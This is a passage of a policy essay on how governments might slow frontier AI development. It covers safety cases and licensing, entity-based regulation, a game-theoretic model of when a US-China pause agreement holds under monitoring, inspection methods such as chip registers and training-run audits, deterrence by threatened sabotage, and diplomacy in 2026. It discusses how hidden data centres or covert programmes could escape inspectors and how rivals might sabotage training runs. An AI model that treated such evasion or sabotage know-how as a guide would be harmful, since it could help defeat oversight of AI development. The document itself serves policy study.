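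The central objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies and investors pressed for approval. Westover expects that dangerous models would get through with official approval. Loose standards would also make it easy for an auditor to favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

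Westover adds that even a perfect test of deployments would be a poor way to set the pace. It would not account for the theft of a dangerous model's recipe before the company had deployed anything. It might also stop companies too late, because stopping could take longer than expected. And companies might release less, or run fewer tests in which a model could misbehave, which would give the public a false sense of security.

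Amodei's November principles answer some of this, but they do not solve the problem of judgement. They cover training and internal use, and the required risk assessments include security, so a regulator could halt a training run because thieves might steal the resulting model.

Defenders of risk-based approval can also argue that it rewards companies for using safer algorithms, which blunt limits such as a research compute cap do not. Lifland and colleagues, from the same organisation as Westover, conceded in August that a well-run approval regime would be ideal. Companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, since these would lower each company's assessed risk. Lifland and colleagues still preferred simpler limits, because a regime based on subjective judgement holds up less well under an incompetent or malicious government.

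Another reply is that if a company must prove its model is safe and nobody knows how to do that, the regulator should refuse approval. This makes the burden of proof more important than the quality of the assessments. Given the current state of the science, requiring companies to show safety would amount to a pause on dangerous models, while requiring the government to show an unacceptable risk would let nearly every model through. OpenAI's blueprint favours companies even more, since they could also release a model if the evaluator did not respond.

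Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company, and it is slow. In the same essay that proposes FAA-style rules for AI, Amodei complains that a typical drug takes seven or eight years to get through. Westover lists excessive delay as a further risk of safety cases, because an adversary might build powerful AI first. A government seems unlikely to keep refusing its most valuable companies for years on the ground that the science is not ready. Political pressure would probably lower the standard of proof instead, so this reply does not answer Westover's main objection.

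For now, safety cases are better used alongside a limit that does not depend on them. Westover favours a six-month lag before new models may help with AI research, a cap on research compute, or both, while researchers develop a real science of risk assessment. A regulator could then demand a safety case for each new model without relying on it to control the overall pace of capability gains.

### Whether licences protect the leading companies

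Critics have suspected since Altman's testimony that large AI companies want licences to keep out competitors. The cost of applying is a good reason to worry, because $20 million for testing, audits and lawyers would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion budget. Incumbents can also help write the tests. Khan observes that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with.

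OpenAI's blueprint would cover only the most capable systems, to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law." Khan replies that its tests and audits would still burden a startup just as it reached the frontier. How much that mattered would depend on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for the tests and audits.

A licence that kept newcomers out while the incumbents went on improving their models would repeat the pattern of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A release licence comes closest, because it raises the cost of entering the market without limiting research. With fewer companies at the frontier, an agreement to slow down might be easier to reach, since the most successful arms limits involved only a few countries. But those companies would also have more power and fewer rivals to expose their mistakes.

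In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed sparing newcomers by regulating companies based on their size as AI developers rather than the compute used for a particular model. As an example, they suggested that the rules could apply to companies that spend around $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Startups and universities would be exempt even if they trained a single large model.

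Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that this trigger would fit the risks better. Much of a model's ability now comes from post-training and inference, which a threshold based on training compute can miss. Weak security and reckless internal use of AI are failures of a company as a whole, and they can do harm before it releases anything. The paper focuses more on whom to regulate than on how strictly, but the same trigger could be used for a licence to operate.

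SB 53 and the RAISE Act are partly entity-based because they include a revenue test. Spending is a better measure for limiting capability gains, because a lab that spent billions on research and sold nothing would escape a revenue test. That lab might still be closer to the frontier than any company the test covered.

The main drawback of exempting smaller companies is that some of them may build dangerous models cheaply. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, although the research behind it cost far more. Governments could keep a separate rule for any model with a specified dangerous ability, whoever made it. The exemption does little harm at first to the narrower goal of slowing the leading companies, because they spend far more than $1 billion a year.

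The exemption answers most of the entrenchment objection, but it makes favouritism harder to avoid. When a rule covers only five or six companies, officials know every applicant, and each refusal helps particular rivals. Fixed limits that apply equally to every company leave less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval. Smaller American companies and Chinese developers would also narrow the gap while the leaders waited. The smaller American companies would come under the same rules only when their spending crossed the threshold. American law could keep Chinese models out of the American market but could not require their developers to apply for permission to train.

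## Whether rival states could verify and sustain joint restraint

American law cannot bind a Chinese developer, so every limit on American companies meets the objection that a country that slows its own leading companies gives the lead to a rival. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

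Lifland and colleagues reply that the followers would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured.

### How long a leader could stop before a follower caught up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put the reply into a mathematical model. A follower's own research moves it forward by some amount a each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap G that remains, so its speed is a + δG. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

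T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here u measures copying relative to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Suppose the gap is six units and the follower initially advances one unit a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. Once the gap has shrunk to three units, only half as much is left to copy, so the follower's speed falls to 0.6 units a month. By the end it is 0.2. Closing the gap therefore takes about 12 months, compared with six at a constant speed.

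Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as models improve and chips accumulate, gives a similar result. Gan took two assumptions from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, and calculated that the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress from copying. In the simpler version of the model, with the same catch-up time, the share from copying would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

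A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In the model, it keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, and matching that pace takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute. A 15% cap on research compute would be well above this minimum. But the 0.9% figure assumes that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally good models. If it ran at half the leader's speed, the same formula would give a minimum of 12.5%. A shrinking lead also leaves the leader less time to react to a surprise, even if the follower never overtakes it.

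### Domestic limits that could raise the global risk

Gan also tested several domestic rules on a leader whose rival keeps racing. The simulation runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under two assumptions about how the danger ends.

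| What the leader does while the follower races | The first country to finish ends the danger | The danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capabilities research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Lets only older models help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps its estimated risk in each month | 97% | 99% |

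Amodei's waiting period is a rule of the fourth type, and licensing based on risk assessments resembles the fifth. These rules cut the chance that the leader's own programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65% respectively. But they raise the global risk in the first column because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one.

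That result depends on the first column's assumption that whichever country finishes first makes the other's programme harmless, perhaps by intervening to stop it. In the second column, which drops that assumption, neither rule does worse than racing, although neither helps much. Gan's finding is a good reason to worry about a leader that slows down alone and late, but it is weak evidence against waiting periods that also bind the rival.

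### Why an agreement to pause would weaken over time

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 27%, only slightly below the 29% for a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger.

Each country would still be tempted to cheat, and the temptation would grow because companies keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts a secret programme in month 24 therefore has 16 times as much compute as it had when the pause began, while the leader's models have not improved. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

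To find out when an agreement would fail, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. For each country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race is worth 1.0, and getting away with cheating is worth 3.2. If one country catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

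"In time" means before the follower catches up. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months to react, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a reduction larger than that, and m cannot exceed 0.0556. The agreement therefore works only while w is at least 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556).

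| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Detection rate needed, per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would prefer racing, which has a value of 1.0, to paying for enough monitoring, even though the visible gap between their models has not changed.

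Monitoring at this level makes cheating not worth the risk, but if a government cheated anyway, its secret programme would still have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### What would make an agreement last longer

Gan changes one condition at a time in a planned pause of 36 months:

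| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It never starts |
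| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring preserves almost all of the pause. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the pause was due to end. Gan estimates that matched safety research cuts the risk under a joint pause by about a third, which gives both countries more to lose if the agreement collapses.

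Near-equal rivals are harder to restrain. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between such rivals could at least begin. Chip export controls are therefore more useful for a joint pause than for domestic limits, because they keep the follower's catch-up time long. But they also give China a reason to see the pause as a way to lock in its disadvantage.

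The dates deserve little confidence. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and chose the monitoring costs and most of the probabilities as illustrations. When Gan replaces the risks in this game with those from the simulation, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the leader's own programme carries a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the agreement lasts about three days, because the countries gain too little from restraint to justify the monitoring costs.

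Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The dates are also too optimistic because Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the risk from what inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason rivals refuse inspections.

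The trend is more reliable than the dates, because any pause that lets chips accumulate makes cheating faster over time. An agreement that also stopped compute from growing would largely remove this problem. The limits on chip production in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could stop that growth.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would probably start with chips. They could record each chip's serial number at the factory and check later that it was in a declared data centre. Export licences could not replace these checks, because they cover a chip's sale and do not show where it is a year later. There is no international register of AI chips.

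Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to find, because a site with 100,000 leading chips needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Small sites are much easier to hide, and even a perfect list of sites would not show what the chips inside were doing.

Checking the work itself is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking training runs, in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors later choose one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer they trust, and see whether the result matches the fingerprint. This can show that a developer described a run honestly. Inspectors must also account for the rest of the time on every chip to rule out an undeclared run.

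Random checks can be effective if inspectors recognise what they find. Suppose 5% of the jobs in a declared data centre break the agreement and inspectors examine 50 jobs at random. They have a 92% chance of picking at least one forbidden job. If they recognise a forbidden job only half the time, they still have a 72% chance of detecting a violation, well above the 32% in Gan's example. The greater danger is therefore a data centre that inspectors do not know about, or work that they cannot tell apart from permitted research.

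A complete halt would reduce that second problem. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute to run models for customers. All training would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge which training improved capabilities. They would still have to check that the customers were real and were not doing AI research for the company.

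Finally, inspectors could interview researchers, who may know about a secret project that leaves few physical signs. This works best if researchers can report violations without fear, which is hard to ensure in a secret state programme.

Some of what verification requires is already in place inside the United States, where evaluators such as METR work within leading companies, though on the companies' terms. The United States and China have no agreed system of inspection. American evaluators' access to Anthropic also does little to show whether either government would let the other's officials into its most valuable laboratories.

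### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in summer 2026, describes how an agreement could work. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Each side can examine the other's research.

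For most of its first six years, Plan A would slow the leading companies without stopping them. Supporters can argue that the world would get many of AI's benefits and that safety researchers would have better models to study. But the schedule may already be too slow, since some forecasters expect AI to match top experts by 2030. The AI Futures Project itself now wants a pause as soon as possible.

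The length of the pause is another problem. None of the examples Gan reports sustains an agreement for five years, although most assume a planned pause of only three years. Plan A would need cheap monitoring from the start or firm limits on new chips. It might also need to tighten its inspections every year, because a response time that was safe in 2035 would be too slow by 2038.

Open research would help inspectors notice forbidden work, but it would also make it harder to control the spread of dangerous AI. Other countries and companies could use the findings to build dangerous systems in less time, so two governments alone could not sustain the pause for long.

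Plan A also begins with an international agreement, before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic limits and extend them to other countries. Starting domestically would give inspectors practice and test whether a limit worked on a willing company before two hostile governments relied on it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different approach that requires neither trust nor inspections. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage by rivals would deter every country from trying to gain a decisive advantage through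 AI. Rivals could begin by spying on a project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs, and in the extreme case attack its data centres or power plants.

Hendrycks and his colleagues argued that the major powers are already in roughly this position, since AI projects are easy to spy on and data centres are hard to defend. They wanted governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for example by building data centres away from cities. They also wanted to keep chips and model weights from terrorists and rogue states, so their plan combines controls on the spread of AI with a threat meant to deter the great powers from improving it.

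The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves through many small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Rivals must also know how close a project is to success, which they may not be able to tell from released models alone. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one.

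Sabotage may also achieve less than the threat implies. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, or what researchers have learned. The targeted country could rebuild within months, although replacing the chips could take longer. A country that expected attacks would spread its computing across hidden or underground sites, which would make sabotage and later inspections harder.

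The threat could also be too dangerous to carry out. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a war, and if that country doubted that anyone would take the risk, the threat would not deter it. A covert cyberattack is a more credible threat, but it would probably cause a shorter delay. Supporters of such threats can respond that repeated delays, even short ones, might persuade a country that a rush for dominance was not worth attempting.

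Threats of sabotage could also support an agreement. In Gan's harshest case, restarting a race is so dangerous that a country would not do it even after catching a rival running a secret project. A limited cyberattack on that project would be a more believable punishment, but this deterrent would still depend on inspections good enough to find the project.

### US-China diplomacy up to December 2026

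In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University noted that trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination, and expected the talks to lean towards export controls and rules for models.

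Unlike American officials, Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times. They also thought further restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. American accusations of AI theft added to the distrust. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) still saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

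The United Nations discussed AI in the same week that Xi visited Washington. On September 21, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On September 23, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to go further and halt recursive self-improvement.

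At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI", but the two texts otherwise describe much the same agreement. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

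A hotline could help prevent a disaster. If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick call might persuade officials that no government had ordered the attack. A call could also clear up a false alarm during a future pause, a possibility that Gan's game leaves out. But a hotline would not itself limit AI capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missiles.

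As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said that the dialogue would also let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

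Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) instead describes him as opposing global regulation. A president who rejects only global rules could still accept strict limits at home, but either position makes an international limit on capability gains unlikely while he holds it.

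Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. He also called for much wider use of AI in industry. China's public position is therefore friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but a promise of human control does not commit a country to weaker models or slower development.

The main result in Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to keep improving their models. Vaynman and Volpe thought restricting use was more achievable than restricting what countries possess. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and have yet to settle tariffs.
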